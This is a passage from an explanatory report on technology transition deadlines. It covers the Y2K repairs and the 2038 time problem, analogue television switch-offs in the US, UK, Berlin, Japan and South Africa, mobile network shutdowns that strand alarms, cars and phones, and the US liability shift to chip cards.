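It is much harder to say what would have happened to the large systems that run payrolls, banks and benefit offices if nobody had repaired them. Nearly every large owner made repairs, including those in Italy, so there is no unrepaired group to compare. Reports of trouble are also unreliable. The Senate Special Committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's own list of incidents, which it could not verify, includes faults at more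 than 15 percent of France's small businesses and an Italian court system that erased its 1999 data.

The two sides disagree less about policy than it seems. Quiggin accepts vigorous repair of critical systems, so the dispute is mainly about the rest. A proper evaluation might have shown how much was spent on critical systems and how much on others, but governments never carried one out. Some 25 years later, Quiggin noted in *Y2K* that there was still almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

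### The next fixed date

Many computers with Unix-derived operating systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970. Older ones store the count as a signed 32-bit number, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. They will reach that limit at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count will typically jump to a large negative number, which represents a date in December 1901. Storing the count in 64 bits postpones the problem by billions of years.

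In 2000 the Senate Special Committee expected few difficulties from the 2038 date problem, because it was a limitation of particular software and programmers had learned from the year 2000 to watch for such dates. Most modern computers already use 64-bit time, the main repair for new software. Linux, the most widely used Unix-like system, has supported it on 32-bit processors since version 5.6 in 2020. Debian, a popular edition of Linux, switched nearly all its remaining 32-bit versions in August 2025, but left out the version for old PCs so that existing programs would keep working.

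Equipment already in use is a bigger worry, especially industrial controllers and other small devices that nobody updates or registers. If such devices last 15 years on average, between a quarter and a half of those running in October 2026 will still be running in January 2038.

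## How long did it take to switch off analogue television?

Legislatures and ministers set the deadlines for ending analogue television and could move them, unlike the deadline of 1 January 2000. Several did so as the date approached.

Once analogue broadcasts stop, the owner of an analogue set can keep watching only by buying a digital set, subscribing to cable or satellite, or adding a converter box. Governments wanted the change because digital broadcasting fits more programmes into fewer frequencies, freeing the rest for mobile phones and emergency services.

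### An American target that depended on viewers

In December 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted a digital television standard. Full-power stations received a second channel so that they could temporarily broadcast in both formats. The Balanced Budget Act of August 1997 required them to return the analogue channel by 31 December 2006. However, if 15 percent or more of the households in a local market could not yet receive digital television, the FCC had to grant an extension to any station there that requested one. A household counted as able to receive it if it had a digital set or a converter box, or if its cable or satellite service carried the local stations' digital channels.

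The switch-off date therefore depended on purchases that households would make only if the date was firm. Suppose families buy a converter box only if they expect to lose their analogue picture. If most families in a city expect an extension, few buy, the city fails the test, and the extension follows. If most expect the signal to end, enough of them buy for it to end. Either expectation proves correct, but families can wait without spending anything. Broadcasters also had little reason to hurry, since an extension let them keep both channels. Manufacturers could save money by leaving digital tuners out of cheap sets until an FCC rule required them, in stages from 2004 and in all new sets from March 2007.

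Congress dropped the condition in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005, which the president signed in February 2006. The act set 17 February 2009 as the date when full-power analogue broadcasting would end nationwide, however many viewers were ready. With a firm date, the government could sell the vacated frequencies in advance. Its auction in early 2008 raised about $19 billion, some of which paid for converter boxes. The phone companies that won frequencies had their own reason to oppose a delay.

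It is hard to say how much of the later progress came from the date alone, because the tuner rule and the subsidy arrived at about the same time. By June 2008 Nielsen, which measures television audiences, found only 9.6 percent of households completely unready for the switch. Nielsen's measure differs from the one in the 1997 law, though much of the country might have passed the law's test by then. But the households that were ready had prepared under a fixed date and with a subsidy available.

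### Forty-dollar coupons

The tuner rule did not cover sets people already owned. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade group, estimated that the switch-off would affect 69 million of them. About 45 million were in homes that relied entirely on an aerial, and the other 24 million were mostly spare sets in homes with cable or satellite.

*The Transition to Digital Television*, by the Congressional Research Service, describes how the government helped owners of analogue televisions buy converter boxes, which cost $40 to $70. From January 2008, any household could request up to two $40 coupons from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. Each coupon paid towards one box and expired after 90 days.

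By law, NTIA could send out coupons worth no more than $1.34 billion. Unspent coupons counted towards this ceiling, so each one took up $40 of it until it expired. Demand rose late in 2008, and NTIA reached the ceiling on 4 January 2009. It put new applicants on a waiting list and sent them coupons only as other people's expired.

The coupon shortage was largely a matter of timing. *Testimony of Acting Assistant Secretary Gomez on the Digital Television Transition*, given to Congress in March 2009, reported that 14 million valid coupons were still unspent on 17 February. At $40 each, they tied up $560 million, while filling the waiting list at its peak of 4.2 million coupons would have taken only $168 million. By late March households had redeemed nearly 26 million coupons and let 17.5 million expire, so about 40 percent of the coupons no longer in circulation had gone unused. At that rate,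 some 5.6 million of the 14 million would also expire, freeing more than enough money to cover the list. If the law had let NTIA count on some coupons expiring and issue more than it could pay for, there might have been no waiting list.

Congress provided another $650 million in the economic stimulus law of 17 February 2009. At least $490 million of this was for 12.25 million more coupons, up to $90 million for outreach and technical help, and $70 million for distribution and administration. NTIA cleared the waiting list for coupons by 21 March.

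Some of the people who most needed help could not apply. Until October 2008 the programme turned away nursing-home residents and many people who used a post office box. According to Gomez, tenants in San Francisco's single-room buildings were still ineligible in 2009. A non-profit group gave them donated coupons and installed the boxes.

### The four-month delay

On 8 January 2009 Barack Obama's transition team asked Congress to consider a delay, citing the coupon shortage and weak support for vulnerable viewers. The outgoing commerce secretary, Carlos Gutierrez, opposed a delay and wanted Congress to give NTIA $250 million in extra spending authority so it could send the coupons immediately. Other opponents argued that a new date would confuse viewers who had heard the old one for months, and that stations would have to pay to run two transmitters for longer.

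Gutierrez's remedy would have provided more than enough money to clear the waiting list. It would have done less for people who had a box but needed a new aerial or help with installation. Gomez said that call centres also lacked the resources for the weeks before the deadline. The House first rejected the delay, which fell short of a two-thirds majority, and then passed a revised bill. President Obama signed the DTV Delay Act on 11 February, six days before the original deadline, which the act moved to 12 June.

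Stations could still switch early with the FCC's agreement, and 417 did so on 17 February, after 220 others had switched. In markets where the local stations of all four major networks wanted to switch early, the FCC made at least one keep broadcasting news and emergency information in analogue.

| Date of Nielsen's count | Households completely unready |
|---|---|
| June 2008 | 9.6 percent |
| January 2009 | 5.7 percent |
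| 15 February 2009 | 4.4 percent |
| 15 March 2009 | 3.6 percent |
| 12 April 2009 | 3.2 percent |
| 10 May 2009 | 2.9 percent |
| 7 June 2009 | 2.5 percent |

In the month before the original deadline, the share of households not ready for the switch-off fell by 1.3 percentage points. It then took 16 weeks to fall by another 1.9 points, about a third of the earlier pace. About 2.8 million households were unready just before the new deadline, down from 6.5 million a month before the original one. People may have hurried less after the postponement, but the coupon shortage also lasted until late March, and the remaining households were probably harder to reach.

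GAO's *Amendments to the Digital-to-Analog Converter Box Program* (2009) cites a Nielsen finding that the least prepared in February included viewers under 35 and African American and Hispanic households, although officials had worried especially about older viewers. In June, 5.1 percent of African American households and 4.3 percent of Hispanic households were still completely unready, compared with 1.9 percent of white households. In a GAO survey in spring 2008, 19 percent of households earning less than $50,000 were at high risk of losing all television, compared with 7 percent of those earning over $100,000.

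### After the signal stopped

The last 971 full-power stations ended their regular analogue programmes on 12 June. About 790 had stopped earlier, so the share broadcasting regular programmes only in digital rose from 45 to 100 percent in one day. In 85 markets, 118 stations kept an analogue signal for up to 30 more days to carry emergency information and instructions on getting digital television.

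The FCC's helpline received over 900,000 calls between 8 and 15 June. Of the calls on 14 June, 28 percent were about setting up a converter box, and nearly half were about reception. A weak analogue signal gives a fuzzy picture, but a weak digital one gives no picture. The FCC had identified 401 stations whose digital signals would miss at least 2 percent of the people their analogue signals had reached. Some viewers lost stations that moved to a lower frequency band on the day of the switch-off, a change that can require a different aerial.

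Nielsen's figures understate the disruption, because a household could have a working converter box and still lose a channel. Even so, the Congressional Research Service reported a week later that the change appeared to be going relatively smoothly.

### The exempt stations

The 2009 deadline did not apply to low-power stations, which serve small areas, or to translators, which relay other stations' signals to places they would not otherwise reach. Many were in rural areas and had little money for new transmitters. Their viewers needed converter boxes that also let analogue signals through, and these were scarce at first.

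In July 2011 the FCC gave these stations until 1 September 2015. It suspended that deadline a few months beforehand, because a coming auction of television frequencies would force many stations to change channels and perhaps replace their equipment twice. The new deadline was 13 July 2021, or January 2022 for stations in Alaska. The last American stations therefore stopped broadcasting analogue television more than 12 years after the full-power switch-off.

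### Berlin, Britain and Japan

Berlin finished before any other large city. Public and commercial broadcasters and the regional regulator signed an agreement in February 2002, digital broadcasts began that November, and the last analogue transmitters went off on 4 August 2003. Fewer than one household in ten relied on an aerial, so few had to convert. The regulator also subsidised commercial broadcasters' transmission costs, but the European Commission later ruled that the subsidy was unlawful state aid. The rest of Germany switched region by region until 2008.

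The United Kingdom began with a conditional target, as the United States had. In 1999 the government said the switch could happen between 2006 and 2010 if digital television was affordable and available to nearly everyone who received analogue. One test was that 95 percent of consumers should have digital equipment. In 2005 the government replaced the conditional target with a timetable that gave each region a date between 2008 and 2012.

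Whitehaven switched off first, as a trial in October 2007, and Northern Ireland finished in October 2012. Transmitters generally stopped broadcasting BBC Two in analogue first and the remaining analogue channels some weeks later, so viewers who had missed the publicity were warned before they lost every channel. A scheme funded by the television licence fee helped older and disabled people install equipment. Switching region by region let staff learn from one switch before the next and spread out the calls for help. Gomez saw the same advantage in the American stations that switched off early, though this was an unplanned result of the delay.

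In 2001, Japan changed its broadcasting law to set a ten-year limit on analogue television, ending on 24 July 2011. Analogue broadcasting stopped that day in 44 of the 47 prefectures. The three prefectures worst hit by the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami had until 31 March 2012.

### South Africa's missed dates

South Africa turned on its digital signal on 1 November 2008 and planned to turn off analogue exactly three years later. SAnews' *Set Top Boxes to go on sale in 2010* (2009) reported that shops would probably not have converter boxes until April 2010, which would have left viewers about 18 months to buy them. In January 2011 the communications minister announced that the country would adopt the DVB-T2 technical standard. According to SAnews' *Digital migration to be completed by 2013* (2011), the cabinet had by then moved the switch-off to December 2013.

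That date passed too, as did the deadline of 17 June 2015 in an international agreement that South Africa had joined. BusinessTech's *15 years late, and no end in sight* lists more than a dozen missed switch-off dates under at least nine ministers. The Constitutional Court found the June 2022 date irrational and unlawful after the broadcaster e.tv challenged it. The Citizen's *SA edges closer to analogue switch-off after 15-year delay* reports that in March 2025 the High Court stopped another switch-off, a few days before it was due, for lack of consultation with broadcasters. The government has met only one of its switch-off targets, in July 2023, when analogue services left the frequencies above 694 MHz. This may have weakened the pressure to finish, since mobile operators wanted those frequencies most.

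In 2022, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said in *Communications and Digital Technologies on end of dual illumination through Analogue Switch-Off* that 11.5 million of the country's 14 million television households already watched by satellite. The rest included many poor households, to which the government had promised free set-top boxes.

Delay has made these households harder to find. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Digital migration progress* that by August 2026 installers had fitted and verified 290,506 boxes, or 72 percent of a target of 401,803. They could not find 52,869 of the registered households. The list dates from September 2015, so many families have probably moved. Another 1,128 refused a box because they had already gone digital or their finances had changed. The government has also registered 88,810 more households, so more work remains than the original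 list implies.

The state has spent nearly 2 billion rand on running both analogue and digital signals. The Citizen's *Here's how much government collected towards digital migration* adds that a public agency wrote off 567 million rand of migration stock in the last financial year. In August 2026 the department had still not chosen a new date, and the migration was still unfinished when ITWeb's *SABC+ positioned as future money-maker* (2026) was published after that year's Africa Tech Festival.

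### Comparing the switch-offs

The table treats a transition as complete when the stations covered had ended all analogue broadcasting. For Japan, it counts only the 44 prefectures that switched off on schedule, which have well over 90 percent of the population. The American full-power switch-off and the British switch-off have two rows each because both countries replaced a conditional target with fixed dates.

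| Transition | Mandate or target adopted | First deadline | Analogue ended | Completion time | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, full-power, from conditional target | August 1997 | December 2006 | June 2009 | 11 years 10 months | 2 years 5 months |
| United States, full-power, from fixed date | February 2006 | February 2009 | June 2009 | 3 years 4 months | 4 months |
| United States, low-power, excluding Alaska | July 2011 | September 2015 | July 2021 | 10 years | 5 years 10 months |
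| Berlin | February 2002 | August 2003 | August 2003 | 1 year 6 months | None |
| United Kingdom, from conditional target | September 1999 | End of 2010 | October 2012 | 13 years 1 month | 1 year 10 months |
| United Kingdom, from regional timetable | September 2005 | End of 2012 | October 2012 | 7 years 1 month | None |
| Japan | Mid-2001 | July 2011 | July 2011 | 10 years | None; 8 months in three prefectures |
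| South Africa | September 2008 | November 2011 | Unfinished in late 2026 | Over 18 years | Over 15 years |

Japan's transition took ten years by design, so a long transition has not necessarily gone badly. Setting a date does not guarantee success either. South African ministers named one date after another, which gave viewers little reason to trust the next, and courts could stop a switch-off that the government had prepared poorly. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the fixed dates came with equipment in the shops and money for people who needed help.

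### The next American switch-off

The United States is now considering replacing its digital standard, ATSC 1.0. In 2017 the FCC allowed stations to adopt the internet-based ATSC 3.0, which offers sharper pictures and more precise emergency alerts but doesn't work on most existing sets. Stations that adopt it must, with few exceptions, keep broadcasting their main programme in the old format. This time they have no second channel, so neighbouring stations share transmitters. One might carry several stations' programmes in the new format while the others carry those programmes in the old one.

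The FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (October 2025) proposed to end this duty and let each station choose when to drop ATSC 1.0. The FCC proposed no shutoff date, but asked whether there should be one and whether it should be fixed or depend on conditions such as how many viewers have suitable equipment. A condition based on viewers' equipment would recreate the problem with the 1997 law.

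NAB wants the transition to ATSC 3.0 to have fixed dates of February 2028 for full-power stations in the 55 largest markets and February 2030 for the rest. *Major station groups push for mandatory ATSC 3.0 transition date* (NewscastStudio, 2026) reports that several large station owners also want a deadline. One of them, Nexstar, blames a "cycle of hesitation" in which manufacturers wait for market certainty and broadcasters wait for viewers. *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* (Butts, 2026) reports that public stations asked for flexibility and that low-power stations want any shutdown to be voluntary.

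Viewers are far from ready for ATSC 3.0. By the end of 2024, shops had sold just over 14 million compatible televisions and 300,000 separate converters, enough for at most about one household in nine. By July 2026 about 76 percent of households were within range of an ATSC 3.0 signal, and a broadcasters' group was developing a converter to sell for under $60, according to TV Tech's *NAB*. Unlike in 2009, there is no subsidy to help people buy one.

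The FCC seemed likely to decide by the end of 2026, but its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in early December that it was not "all in" on ATSC 3.0. *Carr* (Tayloe and Daneman, 2026) reports that he was also considering a rival 5G broadcasting system, an auction of broadcasters' frequencies, or no change. He expected the FCC to take up the future of those frequencies in 2027. ATSC 1.0 still has no shutoff date.

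## What happens to devices when their mobile network is switched off?

Mobile networks serve some equipment that its owners rarely look at, such as burglar alarms, emergency phones in lifts, crash alarms in cars and some smart electricity meters. When the network is switched off, this equipment can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. When analogue television ended, by contrast, viewers could see at once that an old set had stopped working.

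### Why operators close working networks

A new generation of mobile technology appears about every ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Decommissioning 3G Networks* (2022). The first generation was analogue, and the later ones, 2G to 5G, are digital. An operator that keeps an old network has to maintain two sets of equipment and split its radio frequencies between them. A week before AT&T began closing its 3G network, Marsh (2022), in *AT&T Guides Customers' Transition from 3G, Unlocking 5G Benefits*, put 3G's share of the company's mobile data at under 1 percent.

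Many devices can depend on a network that carries only a small share of the traffic. An alarm sends only a short message now and then, so millions of alarms can rely on a network that carries almost no data.

Most phones leave an old network without a mandate because people replace them anyway. The FCC's *Public Mobile Services and Personal Communications Services* (2004) gave the usual replacement interval as 18 to 30 months. An alarm radio generally stays in place until a technician visits. A car's radio module usually lasts as long as the car, which is often still in use after the network its maker chose has shut down.

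### The end of American analogue service in 2008

From the early 1980s the FCC required carriers to keep an analogue network running, so that a phone would work in any city and customers could change carrier without buying a new one. By 2002 competition had made the rule unnecessary for most people. That August the FCC announced that carriers could close their analogue networks from 18 February 2008, though it never ordered them to.

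The FCC allowed five years mainly for two groups: people with hearing aids, which few digital phones worked with, and people who kept an old or donated analogue phone only for emergencies. AT&T Wireless argued that the FCC's own figures on phone replacement justified 30 months at most. The FCC replied that those figures measured how long people kept a phone, not how long a donated digital phone would take to reach someone who needed it.

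In November 2006, the Alarm Industry Communications Committee (AICC) and the security company ADT asked the FCC for two more years of analogue service. The FCC refused, saying the industry had enough time and equipment to replace every analogue radio that served as an alarm's main link (Federal Register, 2007). Carriers had to warn each analogue-only customer at least four months before ending service, and again at least 30 days before.

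Three weeks before the analogue requirement ended, the FCC's *Requirement for Analog Cellular Service Expires in February* (2008) cited an industry figure of about one million alarms with analogue radios, out of 26 million alarms. It also said that wireless alarms installed before spring 2006 generally used analogue. Installers therefore kept fitting analogue radios for more than three years after the FCC announced the end date.

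The in-car emergency service OnStar, a subsidiary of General Motors, began in 1996 on an analogue network, and in 2001 it asked the FCC to keep its rule requiring analogue service. WardsAuto reported that 1.5 million cars could be upgraded to digital but that 500,000 in the United States and Canada could not. Some of those 500,000 were 2004 models. OnStar ended its analogue service on 31 December 2007.

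Car owners sued, claiming that the companies had known since August 2002 that the equipment would stop working and had hidden this from buyers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *In Re* (2011), OnStar told customers in notices from June 2003 that analogue equipment might stop working in 2008 if carriers dropped the old network, and in its July 2004 terms that it would stop working. The court refused to let the owners sue as a class because their circumstances and the applicable state laws differed too much, and it did not decide in that ruling whether anyone had concealed anything.

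Bill Ball, an OnStar vice president, told WardsAuto that no digital alternative had existed when the FCC made its decision, and that he expected no similar disruption. Canadian operators began closing a 2G network in early 2015. In a service bulletin covering some 2015 model-year cars, General Motors warned that OnStar subscribers without new hardware might lose service after December.

### AT&T's 3G closure in 2022

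AT&T made its own commercial decision to close its 3G network. It announced the plan in February 2019 and set the shutdown for February 2022. The FCC restricts how telephone companies may end fixed-line services, but it had chosen not to apply those rules to mobile networks.

In May 2021 AICC petitioned the FCC to make AT&T keep its 3G network running until 31 December 2022, when Verizon planned to close its own. Fierce Wireless' *AT&T 3G network sunset sets off alarms for monitor industry* explains that the pandemic had kept technicians out of people's homes. AICC also blamed a chip shortage. AT&T replied that three years was ample notice. Rysavy Research (2022), an industry consultancy, accused alarm companies of poor planning. It pointed out that they had made the same complaint about the analogue shutdown and that ADT had converted nearly all its customers.

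Both sides had a point. According to AICC's *AT&T 3G Sunset Update* (2022), 6 million alarms needed new radios in December 2020, and the industry had replaced about 4 million of them by February 2022. At that pace, nearly 290,000 a month, the last 2 million would have taken another seven months, so the ten-month delay would probably have been long enough. But those 6 million still needed replacing 22 months after AT&T's announcement, and about a year of that time came before the pandemic. Some companies may have expected AT&T to postpone its closure because Verizon had already done so twice, as The Columbian's *Will burglar alarms still work after 3G shutdown* reports.

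The FCC did not act on the petition before the closure. AICC said the commissioners could not resolve it because the Senate had not confirmed a fifth member. The chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, instead helped arrange for some alarms to use T-Mobile's 3G network until July. This worked only where T-Mobile had coverage, and only for radios with a suitable SIM card on one particular management platform. AICC thought several hundred thousand alarms might qualify. Communications Daily's *FCC Unlikely to Delay AT&T 3G Sunset* (2022) adds that AT&T expected each of the some 13,000 alarm companies to negotiate separately.

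AT&T began shutting down its 3G network on 22 February 2022, region by region. A day later there were few reports of trouble, according to Communications Daily's *Alarm Industry Faces Outages as AT&T 3G Sunset Starts* (2022). John Brady, an executive at the medical alarm company Connect America, expected problems to emerge slowly, as families learned that an elderly relative had called for help and nobody had come.

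The Pennsylvania Health Law Project's *Certain Life Alert Systems Will No Longer Work Following 3G Shutdown* (2022) cites an AICC survey that found about 2 million devices still on 3G, including hundreds of thousands of medical alarms. Some of these devices were presumably on networks that closed later that year. Millions of cars could also no longer call for help automatically after a crash, because their makers could not upgrade them.

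### Australian phones that could not call for help

Telstra and Optus announced the end of their 3G networks about five years ahead. They planned to finish in June 2024, but in May they postponed the closure to August, and later to 28 October, according to Information Age's *Telstra, Optus begin final 3G shutdowns*.

The main worry was 4G phones. Some lacked the feature needed to make calls over 4G. Others made ordinary calls over 4G but switched to 3G for Triple Zero (000), the emergency number. After the closure, owners of this second group could still make ordinary calls and use the internet, with no sign that an emergency call would fail. Authorities asked people not to dial Triple Zero as a test.

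A Senate inquiry found Australia "inadequately prepared" for the 3G shutdown, according to the Times News Group's *3G shutdown delayed until October* (2024). Finder's *3G shutdown delayed by Telstra, Optus* cites a consumer body's estimates that up to 77,000 phone users would be unable to reach the emergency number, Triple Zero, and that about 200,000 medical alarms relied on 3G.

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the regulator, did not stop the closure but required phone companies to find the affected phones and cut them off completely. Under the rules in ACMA's *Identifying and managing mobile phones that can't access 000 emergency call service* (2024), a company had to warn the customer several times and then end service to the phone 28 to 35 days after the first warning. Some earlier warnings also counted. Telstra began blocking phones just after midnight on the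 day of the closure.

Blocking a phone that still makes ordinary calls turns a hidden fault into an obvious one. Most people will replace a dead phone within days, but they might carry a phone with a hidden fault for years. However, blocking left customers who could not quickly afford another phone unable to make any calls.

### Europe's emergency call system for cars

A European Union law required carmakers to install equipment for networks that operators would soon want to close. The system, eCall, automatically dials the emergency number 112 after a serious crash and sends the car's location. Access Partnership's *Europe upgrades eCall to 5G* dates the requirement for new car models to April 2018. Its technical standards relied on 2G and 3G, which hold a line open for each call, while 4G and 5G send calls as packets of data.

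By March 2024, operators in member states were planning to switch off 2G and 3G between 2025 and 2030, according to EENA (2024), the European association for emergency numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024) had just updated the standards, and tests for 4G and 5G equipment were due to apply from 1 January 2026. IGARR's *EU* (2025) reported that a further act would postpone the latest versions of the standards to 1 January 2027. 3G4G (2026) describes 2026 as a transitional year, after which newly approved models must meet those versions.

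Carmakers will also have to change the equipment in new cars of models approved earlier. This requirement applies to all new registrations from 1 January 2027, according to Particle News' *Vodafone sets September 2028 2G shutdown*.

None of these rules covers cars already on the road. Vodafone plans to phase out 2G in Britain by 2030, according to Highways News' *Vodafone 2G switch off heralds introduction of NG eCall*. Particle News reports that Vodafone plans to end 2G, apparently in Germany, for ordinary customers in September 2028 and for certain critical devices in December 2030. By then the oldest cars covered by the 2018 rule will be about 12 years old, and cars sold in 2026 with the old equipment will be only 4. ADAC, the German motoring club, warns that millions of cars could lose automatic emergency calls.

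ACMA's rule required that a phone be able to reach Triple Zero, whereas the European rule specified a method. A rule like ACMA's, based on the result, would have let carmakers change networks sooner. But a car from one country has to exchange data with an emergency centre in another, which requires a common standard. The Commission could have reduced the problem by setting a date for reviewing the standard before operators began closing networks.

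### Workarounds and who paid for them

Before 2008, a carrier that wanted to end analogue service early needed the FCC's permission, so the FCC could require it to pay for customers to switch to digital. *FCC Grants Cellular Carrier a Waiver of Analog Carriage Requirement* (CommLawBlog, 2007) reports that Corr Wireless received permission on condition that it offered its remaining analogue customers a free switch. A 2006 FCC order set a similar condition for seven remote sites in Alaska, where the carrier had to supply free digital phones to people who used hearing aids or needed a phone only for emergencies.

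AT&T needed no such permission in 2022, so its help was voluntary. It shipped about 2 million free or discounted phones and gave businesses more than $100 million in incentives. It also worked with the alarm industry on a plug-in adapter that connected old alarms to 4G. The adapter did not need a technician to install it, but it was unsuitable for medical alarms and did not meet fire codes for commercial buildings.

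Car owners often paid for their own upgrades. RCR Wireless reported that owners of Mercedes cars from 2001 to 2004 faced prices of $600 to $1,500, less a rebate of $100 to $200. In 2005 OnStar offered free hardware to owners of upgradable cars who signed up for three years of service, and about 4,600 accepted. Owners of cars that couldn't be upgraded got a free year's subscription if they bought or leased another General Motors car.

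Roaming and reduced networks, such as the 2G service that Vodafone plans to keep for critical devices, mostly delay the need to replace the old radio. The owner still has to replace it before the fallback network closes too.

### Does a hard cutoff finish the job?

| Closure | Who decided | Notice | Slippage | Devices still dependent near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, analogue, 2008 | FCC ended the duty; carriers chose to close | 5 years 6 months | None | About 1 million alarms; 500,000 cars with no possible upgrade |
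| AT&T, 3G, 2022 | AT&T | 3 years | None | About 2 million alarms and other devices, including some on other 3G networks |
| Australia, 3G, 2024 | Telstra and Optus | About 5 years | About 4 months | Up to 77,000 phones; about 200,000 medical alarms |

A hard cutoff ends all use of the old network, but it can leave many people without working replacements. When AT&T began closing 3G, alarm companies had replaced about two-thirds of the radios that had needed replacing 14 months earlier. A quarter of OnStar's 2 million analogue cars could not be upgraded at any price. Counting devices as compliant because they no longer connect would make the transition look complete even though their owners had lost the service.

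Alarm companies would hardly have replaced 4 million radios in 14 months without an approaching shutdown date. But a deadline puts pressure only on people who know about it and can act on it. People who wear medical alarms often don't know which network their alarm uses, and have to rely on the supplier to replace the device.

A cutoff also works only on equipment that depends on a service someone can withdraw. An operator can disconnect an old alarm by turning off a transmitter, but a computer that runs without a network would keep working.

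## Did shifting fraud liability bring chip cards to United States shops?

From October 2015, a shop in the United States without a chip reader could still take payments by swiping the magnetic stripe, but it usually had to pay if a swiped chip card turned out to be counterfeit. Chips took over about eight years later, and the shops with the least to lose from fraud were among the slowest to change.

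### How a chip prevents copying

A card's magnetic stripe gives the same unencrypted data at every purchase. A thief can read it once, with a device hidden in a fuel pump or malicious software in a shop's computers, and write it onto a blank card that works in any shop that swipes cards. A chip produces a new code for each transaction (Hayashi, 2025, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*). A thief who records the code from one purchase therefore can't use it for another.

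The chip doesn't prevent fraud in online purchases, where the buyer only types in numbers. It also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen card unless the purchase requires a PIN, and American credit cards generally don't require one. American chip cards kept a magnetic stripe so that they would work in shops without chip readers, and thieves can still copy that stripe.

### Who pays for a counterfeit purchase

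Before October 2015 the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. The new rule changed one of the four possible cases:

| | Terminal reads chips | Terminal reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine card has a chip** | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| **Genuine card has only a stripe** | Bank pays | Bank pays |

The bank recovers the money through a chargeback, which takes the payment back out of the shop's account. The shop can dispute the chargeback. If the shop has a chip reader but the chip fails and the terminal reads the stripe instead, the bank generally still pays.

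The rule also gave banks a reason to issue chip cards, because a bank that did so could pass counterfeit losses on to shops that could not yet read the chips. MasterCard, American Express and Discover also shifted liability for lost and stolen cards to whichever side had the weaker security, but Visa did not.

### A date set by the card networks

Visa announced its plan in August 2011 and MasterCard in January 2012. American Express and Discover followed later that year, and all four set 1 October 2015 as the deadline for shops. The deadline for cash machines was October 2016 for MasterCard and October 2017 for Visa, according to Figliola (2016), in *The EMV Chip Card Transition*. EMV, the name of the chip standard, stands for Europay, MasterCard and Visa, the companies that developed it.

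In many other countries, governments had ordered or led the change to chip cards, but no American law required it. Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* reports that some American sales agents nevertheless told shopkeepers there was an "EMV mandate" and leased them terminals at exorbitant prices.

The United States had waited because the change was expensive and fraud was fairly low. *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (Alter and Neumann, 2015) put the number in use at about 1.2 billion cards and 12 million terminals, and said banks had treated fraud as a cost of doing business. Digital Transactions cites an estimate that banks, shops and cash-machine operators spent $10.5 billion on the change in 2015. All in-person card fraud that year came to $3.68 billion, according to the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018).

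### Cards, terminals and transactions

Progress looks different depending on whether one counts chip cards, shops that accept them, or payments made by chip. At first, the share of payments made by chip was far below the other two shares, because a chip payment needs both a chip card and a working chip reader.

Forecasts made before the deadline were too optimistic about shops. Alter and Neumann reported in May 2015 that the research firm Aite Group expected 59 percent of terminals to accept chips by the end of the year. By the deadline, an industry task force was forecasting 40 percent, according to American Banker's *Oct. 1 Is Just the Start of EMV's 'Next Campaign'*. Visa counted 392,000 shop locations accepting chips in September 2015, about 8 percent of the total.

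Four months after the deadline, a survey by the Strawhecker Group, a payments consultancy, found 37 percent of locations ready for chip cards. Security Magazine's *EMV Merchant Adoption Slower Than Expected* (2016) reports that the firm expected 50 percent by June 2016 and at least 90 percent in 2017. Visa's count was 39 percent at the end of 2016, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Finds Counterfeit Fraud Is Down 52 Percent*. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Visa counts a location only if it has completed a chip payment in the previous 30 days, whereas a shop might tell a surveyor it is ready before its new terminal works.

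Visa continued to publish counts of locations, including in Visa (2017), Visa (2018) and Visa (2019). EMVCo, the standards body that the card networks own, publishes card and transaction figures for all the major networks. Its U.S. figures appear in Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards* and in later reports such as Digital Transactions' *Nearly Two-Thirds of Global POS Card Transactions Now Involve EMV Chip Cards* and *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Count Surpasses 1 Billion*.

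| Year | Cards with chips | Shop locations accepting Visa chip cards | In-person transactions made by chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 26 percent | about 8 percent (September) | 2.0 percent |
| 2016 | 52.2 percent | 39 percent | 18.6 percent |
| 2017 | 58.5 percent | 59 percent | 41.2 percent |
| 2018 | 60.7 percent | 68 percent | 53.5 percent |
| 2019 | – | 80 percent (June) | 63 percent |
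| 2024 | about 68 percent | – | 93.5 percent |

By 2019, shops rather than cards were the main reason people still swiped. Only 72 percent of Visa cards had chips that June, but those cards accounted for 99 percent of the money spent, so most of the cards without chips were probably rarely used.

In Federal Reserve data for 2022, the chip share was nearly 90 percent for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, and 60 percent for prepaid debit cards. Together with the EMVCo figure for 2024, this suggests that chips passed 90 percent of in-person transactions in about 2023. Completion therefore took about 12 years from Visa's announcement. Slippage can't be calculated exactly because the networks named no target share for October 2015, but chips reached 90 percent about eight years after that date.

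The liability rule was not the only reason for the later gains. Many chip terminals can also take contactless payments, which became popular during the pandemic. A shop that bought a terminal in 2020 may have wanted to let customers tap their cards, whatever it thought about fraud.

### Two shops do the sums

A new terminal cost roughly $200 to $1,000. Whether it was worth buying to avoid fraud losses depended on how much a shop sold and how often criminals used counterfeit cards there. Let s be yearly in-person card sales, r the share of those sales that the shop loses to fraud if it keeps swiping, L the terminal's life in years and C its cost. Ignoring interest, the terminal pays for itself if

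$$s \times r \times L > C$$

In *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018) measured shops' fraud losses on Visa and MasterCard payments made without a PIN in the first year after the deadline. Restaurants lost 3 cents for every $100 in swiped payments, while department stores, big-box stores and clothing shops lost 25 cents. When both the card and the terminal used a chip, shops lost almost nothing because the bank paid for the fraud.

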